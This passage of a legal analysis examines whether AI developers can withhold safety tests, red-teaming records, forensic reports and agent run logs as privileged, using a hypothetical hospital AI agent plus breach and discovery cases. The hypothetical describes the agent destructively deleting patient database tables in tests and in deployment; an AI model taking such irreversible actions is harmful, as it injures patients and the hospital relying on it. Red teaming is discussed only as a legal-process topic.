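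In the Library Genesis channel, a lawyer, Jason Kwon, had taken part only by changing its name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang held that the change was not privileged, because a title is protected only if it reveals privileged information by itself. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her reasoning, which relied on an earlier ruling about emails that employees had merely copied to a lawyer. (The reasons for OpenAI's deletion of two book datasets led to a separate dispute about waiver, in which Wang ruled against the company and Stein set her order aside, as reported by Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*.)

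Most of these messages would probably have failed Kavanaugh's test too, because a conversation between engineers that neither seeks nor repeats legal advice has no significant legal purpose. The choice of test matters more for messages like the product manager's email, in which someone asks a lawyer a real legal question alongside a business one.

The ruling on ignored advice could matter a great deal after an accident. Suppose an engineer at the hospital's supplier wrote, "Legal won't like this, but let's launch anyway." The patient would have a good chance of getting this message because it reveals little about what any lawyer said, and it would show that someone foresaw a problem. If the engineer had written, "Legal says the contract won't protect us if the agent deletes records," the company could probably black that sentence out, even though it would be better evidence of what the company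 knew.

Favro advises companies to label privileged documents when creating them and to add a sentence explaining their purpose. If true, that sentence is useful evidence, but it can do little to protect a spreadsheet of ordinary test results, since even when the general counsel created a channel for legal advice, not every message in it was protected.

### Google's "Communicate with Care" training

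In a program called "Communicate with Care", Google trained employees who were writing about certain business deals to add an in-house lawyer to the message, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer for advice. The US Justice Department, which was suing Google for monopolizing internet search, asked Judge Mehta in 2022 to penalize the company for this. It complained that the lawyers often never replied. Google denied misusing the privilege, and Mehta imposed no penalty.

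He returned to the practice in August 2024, when he ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had an illegal monopoly. Google's outside lawyers had withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then reviewed them again, decided they were not privileged and produced them. Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. He still declined to impose sanctions, which would not have changed his conclusion that Google was liable.

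Judge Brinkema heard the government's separate case about Google's advertising technology. In April 2025 she wrote that the company's misuse of attorney-client privilege "may well be sanctionable", but she had already found Google liable on other evidence and did not decide the point.

The training delayed the disclosure of business emails but did not turn them into legal advice, and neither ruling penalized Google for the delay. An AI developer could cause the same kind of delay without training anyone, by setting up its testing software to send every failed test to the general counsel with a standard request for legal advice. If nobody in the legal department reads the messages, it is hard to see how getting legal advice could be even a significant purpose of sending them. But a patient's lawyer would still have to discover the arrangement and challenge it, perhaps thousands of messages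 at a time.

### Red teaming under privilege

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave, for example with misleading requests or hidden instructions, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Done properly, it produces a long record of what the testers tried, how the model failed and what the developer did about it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that companies can be discouraged from documenting their tests, because an opponent might use the record to prove that a company knew about a flaw and did nothing.

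They propose splitting the testing between two teams. One tests the model's general performance for business purposes. The other works under the direction of lawyers and looks for specific legal problems, such as copied text or bias in hiring. Ideally, an outside law firm hires the legal team from a different supplier than the business team's, under a contract that says the work is for legal advice. The reports should connect each finding to a legal risk and go to as few people as possible. They take this model from the retailer Target, which ran two separate inquiries after a data breach and kept the lawyers' inquiry privileged.

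They had found no court ruling directly on red teaming. They expected privilege to apply if lawyers directed the tests to advise on compliance with particular laws, but offered "no guarantees". They also warned that routinely involving lawyers in tests that raised no real legal question could weaken a company's claims. Wang's later ruling on OpenAI's spreadsheet shows how such a claim can fail even when the subject is a legal one, such as copyright.

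Companies do have real reasons to involve lawyers in testing. DLA Piper, a law firm that sells this kind of testing, argues in *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) that engineers often cannot foresee legal problems. A system can work exactly as designed and still break the law because of where a customer uses it. The firm also describes clients who adapted an existing model and assumed that its safeguards still worked. Their engineers often said that a change had not affected the safeguards, but tests showed that it had. That finding is useful to a lawyer but at least as useful to an engineer, and under the primary purpose test the company would have to show which use was the main one.

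The best case for privilege is that it makes testing more candid. This argument is stronger for red teaming than for run logs, because people decide how hard to red-team and what to write down. A tester who expects a jury to read her report might write that "some clean-up requests need further review" instead of "the agent deleted patient records in 4 of 50 tests". She might also stop after ten tests. Either way, the company's engineers might miss the fault.

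Eichen and colleagues describe this incentive but do not measure it. Companies have other reasons to test. Customers avoid products that delete their data, and a company that never looked for an obvious danger may be negligent for that reason alone.

Testing is also becoming an ordinary duty. DLA Piper notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. In the US, the Justice Department told prosecutors in September 2024 guidance to consider whether a company has assessed the risks of its AI and monitors and tests how it works. If a company must test anyway, privilege is less necessary as an incentive. This only partly answers the argument about candor, because a regulator may require much less testing than a worried engineer would do.

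A legal duty to test doesn't rule out privilege either. Barko argued that it did in the case of KBR's investigation, and Kavanaugh rejected the argument. But KBR was trying to find out whether anyone had broken the law, which is a legal question. A test of whether an agent deletes the wrong tables addresses an engineering question, even if a lawyer asks for it. A court could therefore follow *Kellogg* on investigations and still treat routine safety tests as business records.

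Keeping the tests privileged can also make them less useful for safety. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible, from the exercise to regulators or the public. They would limit circulation inside the company to people whose jobs involve the legal risks. Another developer using the same model would then never hear about a fault the tests found, and some of the company's own engineers might not either. If the company shares the results with its engineers to improve the product, the tests look more like ordinary quality control and its privilege claim weakens.

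A company may also want to reveal good test results. DLA Piper notes that the Colorado AI Act, as passed, offered a defense to companies that discovered a violation through red teaming and then fixed it. To use such a defense, a company would have to present its tests as evidence, and it could then hardly keep the rest secret.

### The hospital agent's safety tests (record C)

The company can withhold the general counsel's January request for tests and any advice she gave in reply, at least where these reveal the legal questions she was considering. Whether it can withhold the product manager's email depends on which privilege test the court applies. A judge would probably review the engineers' Slack messages one by one, as Wang did.

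The spreadsheet of 50 prompts and results matters most to the patient. The company would say that its general counsel asked for the tests to advise on liability, and that she needed the results to do so. That argument might succeed in a court that follows *Kellogg*. The patient would reply that any careful developer tests an agent before giving it access to a hospital's systems, and that the company used the results to decide when to launch. Under the primary purpose test, the patient should usually win, especially if the spreadsheet contains nothing about law and the safety team runs similar tests before every launch. The manager's email would help her prove the business purpose, but she might not get to see it.

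Which test applies may depend on where she sues and on what grounds. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits were interpreting federal law, but a negligence claim for injury usually arises under state law, which would also govern privilege. A federal agency enforcing a federal statute would normally face the federal rules, so the same spreadsheet could be privileged against her but not the agency, or the reverse.

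The company would be in a stronger position if it had followed the advice to test on two tracks, with its engineers running their own tests and an outside law firm separately hiring specialists to find out whether the agent could break patient-privacy law. The company could then probably withhold the specialists' report, and the patient would get the engineers' results. If those results included the four deletions, she would lose little by not seeing the report.

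But if the lawyers' tests were the only ones, and the company insists that they were purely for legal advice, it will seem to have launched the agent without any safety testing of its own. It could instead admit that it relied on the tests to decide whether the agent was safe to launch, but that gives them a business purpose. At trial it will probably want to tell the jury that it tested the agent thoroughly, which would risk waiving privilege over the tests.

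Even if all of record C were privileged, the patient's lawyer could ask the safety team under oath whether the agent had ever deleted the wrong tables before launch. Eichen and colleagues write that employees can face such questions even about facts they learned only from a privileged report. But a tester may remember only that the agent deleted something, not which of 50 prompts caused it or what the agent wrote beforehand.

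The secrecy may also have contributed to the accident. Suppose the company responded to the tests by launching the agent without giving it permission to delete tables, and the lawyers shared the results with only a handful of people. The engineer who gave the agent that permission in March might not have seen them. He would have seen that the agent couldn't finish its work without the permission, and found no record of why it had been withheld. The patient's lawyer can ask him whether he knew about the four deletions, and he would have to answer.

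## Can a report on what went wrong be withheld if a lawyer commissioned it?

The company has a better chance of protecting record D, the forensic report, as work product than it had with the safety tests in record C. By the time the outside law firm hired a consultant to explain the deletion, patients had missed operations and lawsuits were likely. But the company would have needed to find out what went wrong even if nobody ever sued, because it had to repair its product.

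Courts have dealt with this overlap mostly in cases about data breaches. When hackers steal customers' data, the company often calls a law firm first, and the law firm hires forensic specialists to find out how the hackers got in. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). Customers may then sue and ask for the specialists' report.

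### The "because of" test

Many federal courts treat a document as work product if the company made it "because of" litigation it expected. That test is hard to apply to a report that also has a use outside litigation, so judges usually also ask whether the company would have produced the report in substantially similar form if it had not expected a lawsuit. If so, the report is not work product, even if a lawyer commissioned it.

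Judges can't observe what the company would have done in that case, so they have to infer it from contracts, invoices and lists of recipients. Because the company must prove its claim, missing evidence counts against it.

Courts also word the test differently. The Ninth Circuit looks at all the circumstances without asking whether litigation was the main or a secondary motive. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, looks for the "driving force" behind the document. A report that served both purposes equally might therefore pass in California and fail in Virginia. Even so, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that most courts require only that the evidence lean moderately toward litigation for work product. Courts often apply some form of the primary purpose test to attorney-client privilege, and many require the evidence to point almost entirely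 to legal advice.

### Four reports that companies had to hand over

In July 2019 the bank Capital One confirmed a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the two signed an agreement with the cybersecurity company Mandiant, which would investigate under the lawyers' direction.

Mandiant already worked for the bank under a 2015 contract and a January 2019 work order, which committed it to respond to incidents, analyze logs and malicious software, help with repairs and write a final report. The new agreement listed the same services on the same payment terms. The main difference was that Mandiant now took its instructions from Debevoise and delivered its findings to the firm first. Debevoise then had the report sent to the bank's legal department and board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's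 accountant. The bank paid for the work from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabeled the budget payments as legal expenses.

A magistrate judge ordered the bank to give customers the report, and District Judge Trenga of the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). Nobody disputed that the bank had expected lawsuits, but it lost because it could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report under the old contract. The bank said that a business report would have focused on repairs, but Trenga was unconvinced because the two agreements covered the same work. He also treated the report's wide circulation as evidence that the bank had needed it for business and regulatory reasons.

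Capital One warned that companies would now either stop keeping a response firm on retainer or hire an unfamiliar one after each breach. Trenga answered that they could use different firms, work orders or teams. Those steps would help protect a report, but they don't fully address the bank's concern about speed, because a new firm has to learn the network while the hackers may still be inside it.

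In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (Boasberg, 2021), Guo Wengui sued the law firm Clark Hill over a cyberattack that exposed his data. Clark Hill said that its usual security company, eSentire, had investigated for business purposes while a second company, Duff & Phelps, investigated for its lawyers. Judge Boasberg concluded that Duff & Phelps had simply replaced eSentire, according to a note on JD Supra. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI. The report also contained advice on repairs and seemed to be the only place where Clark Hill had recorded the facts, according to another JD Supra note.

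Clark Hill also claimed attorney-client privilege, which would have applied only if Duff & Phelps was helping the lawyers give legal advice, as in *Kovel*. Boasberg thought Clark Hill's "true objective was gleaning" Duff & Phelps's expertise in cybersecurity.

Later in 2021 a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to produce a report on a suspected theft of payment card data. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* explains that the court would protect only documents whose "primary motivating purpose" was identifiable or impending litigation. Rutter's only suspected a breach when it hired the investigators, so the court held that it could not yet have expected a lawsuit. This reasoning is rather strict, because a company can sensibly prepare for a lawsuit before it has confirmed the facts. But other evidence also pointed to a business purpose.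 The investigators worked alongside the company's IT staff and sent the report directly to the company, which also paid them directly. The court rejected attorney-client privilege because the report set out facts rather than "opinions and tactics".

The broadest of the four rulings is *Leonard v. McMenamins* (2023), from a federal court in Washington State. After a ransomware attack on the restaurant and hotel company McMenamins, its outside lawyers hired and directed an investigator. The court still held that the investigator's report had a purely business purpose and gave no legal advice. It added that the plaintiffs could have obtained the report even if it had been work product, because it was the only meaningful analysis of the attack. It also expected the company to produce most of the emails it had received from its lawyers on which the investigator was copied.

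The magistrate judge in *Capital One* noted that the plaintiffs could get the bank's event logs and network diagrams. Schwarcz and colleagues infer that plaintiffs with this raw evidence will rarely be able to show substantial need for an expert's analysis of it. The court in *Leonard* gave more weight to the analysis itself.

### Investigations that stayed protected

Hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013. The card industry's rules required a certified investigator to examine the breach and report to the card companies, and Target accepted that the people suing it could have that report. A separate team investigated for Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota privately reviewed material from the second investigation and held that Target could withhold it.

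Many lawyers have since recommended running two investigations, but most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said this was not common practice. One thought people had misread the case. Target had to pay for the card industry's investigation anyway. A company without such a duty would pay for a second investigation mainly to protect the first, and the two teams might interfere with each other.

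In 2017 a California federal court let the credit-reporting company Experian withhold Mandiant's report on a breach at the company. Mandiant had worked for Experian before, as it had for Capital One, but the judge considered the earlier work separate. Mandiant sent the full report to Experian's outside lawyers, while Experian's response team received only a redacted version. The judge reasoned that if the report had mattered more for repairs than for the lawsuit, that team would have received all of it. Experian therefore strengthened its legal claim by keeping part of the analysis from the people repairing its systems.

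A report can be protected even if an existing supplier wrote it or it includes advice on repairs. IBM had worked for the hotel chain Marriott since 2011, and after a data breach Marriott and its lawyers gave it a new work order. In 2021 a federal court in Maryland protected IBM's report, even though it included security recommendations, because the lawyers had hired IBM for a narrow task connected with regulators and with expected lawsuits.

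*FirstEnergy* (2025) concerned a much wider inquiry. The utility began two internal investigations after federal prosecutors brought charges in the bribery affair (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). A trial judge ordered it to give investors the resulting documents. The Sixth Circuit overturned the order before the case had ended, using an exceptional remedy called a writ of mandamus. According to *Sixth Circuit Says It Again*, the court held that the documents were created because the company reasonably expected litigation, not for ordinary business purposes. The company's later use of the findings for business did not defeat privilege (McGuireWoods, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations*, 2025).

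This appears to conflict with *Capital One*, where the report's later circulation counted against the bank. The two can be reconciled if later use is only evidence of why someone commissioned a report. Unlike Capital One, FirstEnergy had no earlier contract promising it the same investigation. Whether its executives had bribed anyone was also a legal question from the start, while how hackers got into a bank is mainly a technical one.

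The rulings are harder to reconcile on whether privilege covers factual findings. The Pennsylvania court refused attorney-client privilege to Rutter's because the report was factual, but the Sixth Circuit treated finding out what had happened as part of giving legal advice. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*, the Sixth Circuit also wanted the rules on internal investigations to be "predictable and certain". The rulings in the data-breach cases do not meet that standard.

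### Who hired, who paid and who read the report

Schwarcz and colleagues identify eight factors in the data-breach rulings. The table below covers the five most useful ones for record D and adds a sixth question, whether another full account of the incident existed:

| Question | Favors protection | Favors disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired the specialist, and when? | Outside lawyers, after the incident, for a distinct task (Marriott) | The company, beforehand, for the same task (Capital One) |
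| Who paid? | The law firm, or the company's legal budget | The company directly (Rutter's), or its cybersecurity budget (Capital One) |
| Who directed the work? | The lawyers, in practice as well as on paper | The company, or specialists working closely with its IT staff (Rutter's) |
| Who received the report? | The lawyers, with a redacted copy for the response team (Experian) | IT staff and the FBI (Clark Hill), or dozens of employees and four regulators (Capital One) |
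| What did it contain? | Material for a specific legal problem (Marriott) | Technical facts and advice on repairs (Clark Hill) |
| Was there another full account? | Yes, from a separate investigation (Target) | No (McMenamins, Clark Hill) |

Judges do not simply count the answers. McMenamins lost even though its lawyers hired and directed the investigator. The last question is probably the most informative, because a full business report shows that the company met its ordinary needs without the lawyers' report. But the business report has to be a real substitute. Capital One pointed to a short internal report, and Trenga found no sign that it resembled what Mandiant would have written for the bank without the lawyers.

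Who paid for the report is weaker evidence, since a company can pay from a different budget without changing the work. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that after *Capital One*, the lawyer's firm sometimes paid the investigators with money the client had given it.

### Reports that investigators never write

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, to find out how concern about privilege affects investigations. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry, and five others, including recruiters and regulators.

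None of the 23 lawyers interviewed in the second stage always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One said about three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before *Capital One*, and at most a quarter did now. Another said opponents would fight hard to get a report, so it was easier to say "I'm sorry, we don't have one." An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

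Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the client had been well protected and was breached anyway, and several avoided one when security had been very poor. As a result, the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to have a written account of what went wrong.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers often kept recommendations out of it. One lawyer described investigators who propose nine improvements to a client that adopts only three. If a later attack exploits a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list becomes evidence that the client ignored a warning. Lawyers usually preferred to pass on such advice orally. Investigators objected that staff leave and forget what they were told, and one pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses that a client needs to block. IT managers also use written recommendations to get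 money for fixes. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether a report could call a server vulnerable.

Lawyers also restricted who heard the findings. Some had the employees who knew the systems best join a call, answer questions and leave before the wider discussion. Insurers almost never received written material from the investigation, even though they were often paying for it. One insurance broker described lawyers presenting slides that insurers could not keep or photograph. Some underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, said this kept them from learning which precautions work.

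Not everyone thought these habits did harm. Many lawyers believed that clients could act well on spoken advice, and some dismissed investigators' recommendations as standard text or sales pitches. Early theories can also be wrong. One lawyer described a chief executive who blamed a breach on the IT director's infected computer, until timestamps showed that the attack had begun earlier. An email about that theory could have misled a jury.

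The researchers found much less evidence that fear of disclosure discouraged security testing before a breach. Most people they asked thought the benefits of testing outweighed the legal risk. That weakens the argument that companies need privilege to run tests like those in record C. However, some lawyers toned down alarming assessments or left them in draft.

Interviews cannot show how often any of this happens across the industry. The 5% figure is one investigator's estimate, and the researchers did not record how many of the people they invited refused. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' approved lists, and investigators at 65% of the equivalent forensic firms, but they left out companies' in-house lawyers. Participants also had reasons to blame other professions, because investigators sell reports and lawyers earn fees for running investigations.

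The interviews also cannot show that the *Capital One* decision caused reports to disappear, or that companies suffered more attacks as a result. Woods and colleagues found that insurers typically negotiated forensic firms' prices down by about 30%, which might by itself make long reports less common. The researchers sent participants a summary of their findings and received mostly positive feedback, which makes it more likely that they described the practices correctly but does not show how common those practices are.

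Law firms' published advice supports part of the account. Greenberg Traurig tells companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm, and to give important updates by phone where possible. Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response* suggests hiring the investigator through counsel under a three-party agreement.

The study offers some support for the Supreme Court's prediction in *Upjohn* that companies will investigate less thoroughly without privilege. But many of the harmful practices were attempts to qualify for privilege, so more rulings like *Experian* would not necessarily improve investigations. The study proposes combining confidentiality that does not depend on lawyers with new duties to disclose evidence.

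### The forensic report on the deletion (record D)

Suppose the law firm hired the consultant two days after the deletion. The consultant had never worked for the company, the law firm paid the bill, and only the law firm received the report. These facts all support the company's claim of privilege, but they do not show whether it would have commissioned much the same report anyway.

The patient should ask what the company normally does after a failure. If its engineers wrote a full review of each of the last 12 serious outages, they probably would have reviewed this one too. If they did review this one, and the consultant worked separately, record D resembles Target's second investigation. The company could probably withhold it, and the patient would get the engineers' review. If the general counsel told the engineers not to write a review because the consultant was handling it, record D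 replaced an ordinary business document. The patient could then rely on *Wengui*, and the missing engineers' review would be some of her best evidence.

The hospital's contract might also help her. If it required the company to explain any serious outage within 30 days, the company would have needed the consultant's findings for its customer as well as for its lawyers.

The company will find it difficult to use the report without weakening its claim to withhold it. Its engineers need to know why the agent deleted the tables before they deploy it at another hospital. If they all receive record D, the patient can cite *Capital One* against that claim. In a court bound by *FirstEnergy*, the company could reply that using the findings for repairs does not change why the lawyers sought them. That reply works only if the company can show that the lawyers commissioned the report because they expected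 litigation. It would be safer for the engineers to investigate the fault themselves and leave liability to the consultant.

Attorney-client privilege is a weaker claim for most of the report. Under *Kovel* and *Ackert*, it might cover the consultant's explanation of the run log, but probably not tests that uncovered new facts. The patient would also cite *Leonard*, because a technical account of a deletion does not itself contain legal advice.

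If record D is work product, the patient can still seek its factual parts by showing substantial need, as with record B. If she has the run log, the company will say her own expert can analyze it, so her argument for substantial need is much stronger if the log is gone.

The patient would be worse off if the consultant had reported only by telephone. When one side hires an expert for litigation but will not call them at trial, Rule 26(b)(4)(D) lets the other side question that expert only in exceptional circumstances. She could still question the company's engineers, but they may never have heard the consultant's explanation. The accident investigator might lose even more than the patient, who mainly needs to prove fault, because the investigator needs to know how to prevent another deletion.

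### How AI accidents differ from data breaches

The interviews concerned cyberattacks, and their lessons may not all apply to AI. A breach often depends on how one company set up its own network, but the hospital's supplier may have sold the same agent to 200 other hospitals. A report that identifies a fault in the agent could become evidence in many lawsuits, which could make lawyers even more reluctant to have one written. Keeping the fault secret would also do more damage, because all the other hospitals might be exposed to it.

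Insurers could bring the same habits to AI accidents. Woods and colleagues found that policyholders who called an insurer's emergency line usually reached a law firm, and that four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers in their survey. If an AI agent deletes a database and insurers treat it as a cyber incident, the same lawyers may be in charge from the first call.

Other differences make a claim of privilege harder to sustain. The supplier has an obvious commercial reason to find out why its product failed. It may also begin investigating before it knows anything has gone wrong. A deleted database is easy to notice, but an agent could rank emergency patients slightly wrongly for weeks before anyone noticed. Under the reasoning in *Rutter's*, a report commissioned to find out whether there was a problem might not qualify as work product.

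Delay may also do less harm when an AI agent fails than when a network is hacked. Forensic investigators complained that hackers can remain in a network while lawyers negotiate a contract, but a company can often switch off a faulty agent and then investigate. Delay would still do harm if the logs expired in the meantime.

The most important difference may be that outsiders can sometimes test the system themselves. A customer whose data was stolen cannot lawfully break into the bank's systems to see how the thieves did it. But another hospital that uses the same agent could give it a copy of a database and ask it to clean up, much as the authors and publishers tested ChatGPT and Claude for their copyright cases. If the agent deletes tables there too, the patient has evidence of the fault without seeing record D. The other hospital would need the same setup, though, and its test could not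 show why the engineer gave the agent permission in March to delete tables.

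## How can anyone tell what is being withheld?

To challenge a claim of privilege, the patient must know the company is withholding something. She cannot read record D, the forensic report, to check whether it is privileged, so she depends on the company's lawyers to tell her that it exists and why they are withholding it. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, a list of the documents their side is withholding.

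### What a privilege log contains

Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds relevant material as privileged must say so and describe the material. The description must "enable other parties to assess the claim", as quoted by the law firm Finnegan, without revealing anything privileged. The rule does not require a log, but Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that a log is the main way to comply.

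Individual judges fill in the details. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Westmore of the federal court in northern California repeated the list of fields she requires. An entry for record D that satisfied her might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Forensic report, 46 pages |
| Subject | Loss of a hospital's scheduling database on 17 June |
| Author | J. Ortiz, outside consultant |
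| Recipient | K. Shah, partner at the company's outside law firm |
| Date | 8 July, sent the same day |
| Confidentiality | The law firm has kept the only copy |
| Basis | Work product. The firm hired the author on 19 June because it expected patients to sue |

The patient would learn from this that an outside specialist had investigated, and for whom, but not whether the company's engineers had also reviewed the failure. She would have to question the engineers under oath to find out, and their answer could determine whether record D is work product.

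The last field gives only the lawyers' own account of the document. In *Principal Growth Strategies, LLC v. AGH Parent LLC* (Laster, 2025), a Delaware state case, one side withheld a contract with a financial adviser. Under the contract, everything the adviser wrote would count as prepared at counsel's direction and would carry a privileged label. Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that such a provision does not bind the court and only the substance of the work could justify a claim. The same would apply to a similar provision in a forensic consultant's contract or an AI agent's standing instructions.

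### The log entry in *Heppner*

Heppner's lawyers had to describe the 31 documents he had made with Claude. The lawyers listed them as AI-generated "analysis conveying facts to counsel for [the] purpose of obtaining legal advice", according to *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026).

The description showed that an AI system had produced the documents and that they contained facts meant for a lawyer. It left out that no lawyer had asked for them and that Heppner had used a consumer service. Judge Rakoff counted both facts against Heppner. Prosecutors had already seized the documents, but an opponent in a civil lawsuit might have only the description, which sounds like a description of an ordinary letter to a lawyer.

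Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* advises companies that their privilege log entries for AI outputs should show counsel's involvement and the connection to litigation. To be useful to the other side, an entry would also name the AI system, the type of account, who wrote the prompts and who asked for the work. These details would rarely reveal legal advice.

### The 2025 amendments

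Lawyers used to argue about privilege logs late in a case, often after they had questioned the main witnesses. Since 1 December 2025, an amended Rule 26(f) has required the two sides to discuss at the start of a case how and when they will describe what they withhold, and to give the judge their views. Under a matching change to Rule 16, the judge may put the arrangements in the scheduling order, which sets the timetable for the case.

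*December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (Berman, 2026) quotes the official notes in which the rule-makers explained their reasons. They recognized that describing withheld documents can be very burdensome. They also thought that a log served near the end of discovery could cause serious problems, and that it would often be better for a company to hand over documents and log entries in batches. The judge could then settle a dispute over an early batch, and both sides could apply the ruling to later ones.

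The amendments do not prescribe a format, because the rule-makers thought no single method would suit every case. The parties do not decide alone, since a judge can order a method that one side opposes. This flexibility could help companies that want shorter logs. The American Association for Justice (2024), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had pointed the rule-makers to cases in which companies claimed too much privilege. In one, from 2021, a federal court in Maryland found that a security vendor's incident response was mainly business activity that would have happened without lawyers.

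### How to log 40,000 events

The company would normally have to produce record A, the run log, so it would not need to list it as withheld. But suppose the agent was collecting evidence for the billing dispute with the hospital, and the company claims the entire run log as work product. Its 40,000 events fall into 80 sessions, each covering one task from the lawyer's first instruction to the agent's last output. The company could list them in several ways:

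| Method | Entries | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per session | 80 | The date of each task, which lawyer set it, and a line such as "collecting evidence for billing dispute" |
| One entry per event | 40,000 | What kind of event each one was, and why the company is withholding it |
| By category | 4 | That the company is withholding 200 instructions from lawyers, 9,800 passages of reasoning text, 15,000 commands and 15,000 replies from other software |
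| By metadata | 40,000 | The time, account and software tool for each event, but no reason for withholding it |

Metadata is information a computer stores about a file, such as its author and date. Software can export it in minutes, while a person has to write each entry in a traditional log. *eDiscovery Case Law Update* (Rosenthal, Favro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's lawyers once spent more than 14,000 hours rechecking nearly 140,000 log entries. That is about six minutes each, and at that rate 40,000 events would take 4,000 hours, although most events are shorter than an email.

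For emails, a metadata log gives the names and dates but not the reason for claiming privilege. A party that has agreed to this format may have to accept it. eDiscovery Today's *Metadata Only Privilege Log Motion Denied by Court* (2024) reported that in *Linet Americas v. Hill-Rom* (2024), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois accepted a metadata-only log because it complied with the parties' agreement. The company that wrote the log had also blacked out some of the metadata. Berman (2024) thought its opponent had made an avoidable mistake by not asking for further information that the agreement allowed it to get.

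Metadata reveals much more when the record is a run log. One row might show that the agent used a tool called "delete_table" at 02:14, which is much of what the patient wants to know. The company would therefore probably resist this format or try to black out the tool names, so the patient should ask for the tool names when the two sides first discuss logging.

Logging documents by category saves the most work but hides the most information. Laster compared choosing a category to Goldilocks's problem. If the category is too small, the company might as well list the documents separately, and if it is too large, the documents will not be similar enough to judge together. The log in front of him put 17,181 documents into 11 categories, the largest of which held 9,347. In the hospital example, "15,000 commands" is too large a category because it mixes commands that copied invoices with the one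 that deleted the tables. Sidley (2022) described a New York federal ruling that the defendants' categories were too vague and that they could either add detail or provide the metadata.

No court seems to have decided whether an agent session is one document or thousands. It would be sensible to list each session as one document but decide privilege separately for each part. The patient could learn what exists from eighty entries, and nobody would read 40,000. But if the company could also *withhold* each session as a unit, one privileged instruction at the beginning would hide the 499 events after it. Judges have rejected similar arguments about other records. Rosenthal and colleagues report that, in litigation over implanted catheters, the makers withheld ordinary business documents because someone had attached them to privileged emails. The judge ordered the makers to produce any such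 attachment they had not already produced from another source.

### Amazon's log and the Federal Trade Commission

Agencies can require similar lists before any lawsuit. Rule 2.11 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection and competition agency, requires a company that withholds material from an investigation to supply a detailed log. The log must let FTC staff assess the claim to withhold each document, including attachments, and a lawyer responsible for the review must attest to the log. The staff can agree to a simpler format.

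*Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025) shows that such a log may be of little use. In March 2021 the FTC began investigating whether Amazon had enrolled customers in its Prime subscription without their clear consent. In October 2022 an Amazon lawyer certified under penalty of perjury that the company's logs gave the basis for what it was withholding. The agency sued in 2023. In 2024 it twice asked Amazon to recheck its privilege claims, partly because many entries showed an in-house lawyer receiving a document but not replying. Amazon's outside lawyers answered that in-house lawyers often give advice by phone or in meetings, and that the agency misunderstood how they work.

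That explanation is plausible, and the FTC could not disprove it from the log alone. About a year later, Amazon rechecked the log, withdrew 91% of its claims and released 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as it had produced during the entire FTC investigation. Many arrived just before or after the discovery deadline, when the agency had already questioned important witnesses.

Judge Chun compared some of the entries with the documents they described. One entry described an email as relating to legal advice about company policies, but the email contained no legal advice. In it, an executive had shared a news article about the FTC's questions and told colleagues to be "diligent" about "marking docs and emails". In another email chain, called "Prime Customer Confusion", an employee had added a lawyer to make the conversation privileged.

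Chun held that the conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". The court gave the FTC 90 more days of discovery, formally reprimanded Amazon and its lawyers, and warned them that repeating the conduct could bring harsher sanctions. The penalty was mild for a log that had misled a federal agency, though the FTC had not asked for much more.

### When a judge reads the documents

If the patient doubts an entry, she would usually write to the company's lawyers and then meet them to discuss it. If that fails, she can ask the judge to order disclosure. The judge may decide from the log and sworn statements, or read the documents privately (in camera review).

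A patient cannot get a private review of withheld documents just by asking. In *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, the plaintiffs had to present evidence supporting a good-faith belief that Amazon had wrongly claimed privilege over at least some of the documents. They had an unusual advantage, because Amazon had already produced the documents and was trying to get them back. The plaintiffs' lawyers had read about 500 of them without noticing anything privileged. A patient who has seen only a privilege log would have to rely on warning signs, such as entries that name no lawyer.

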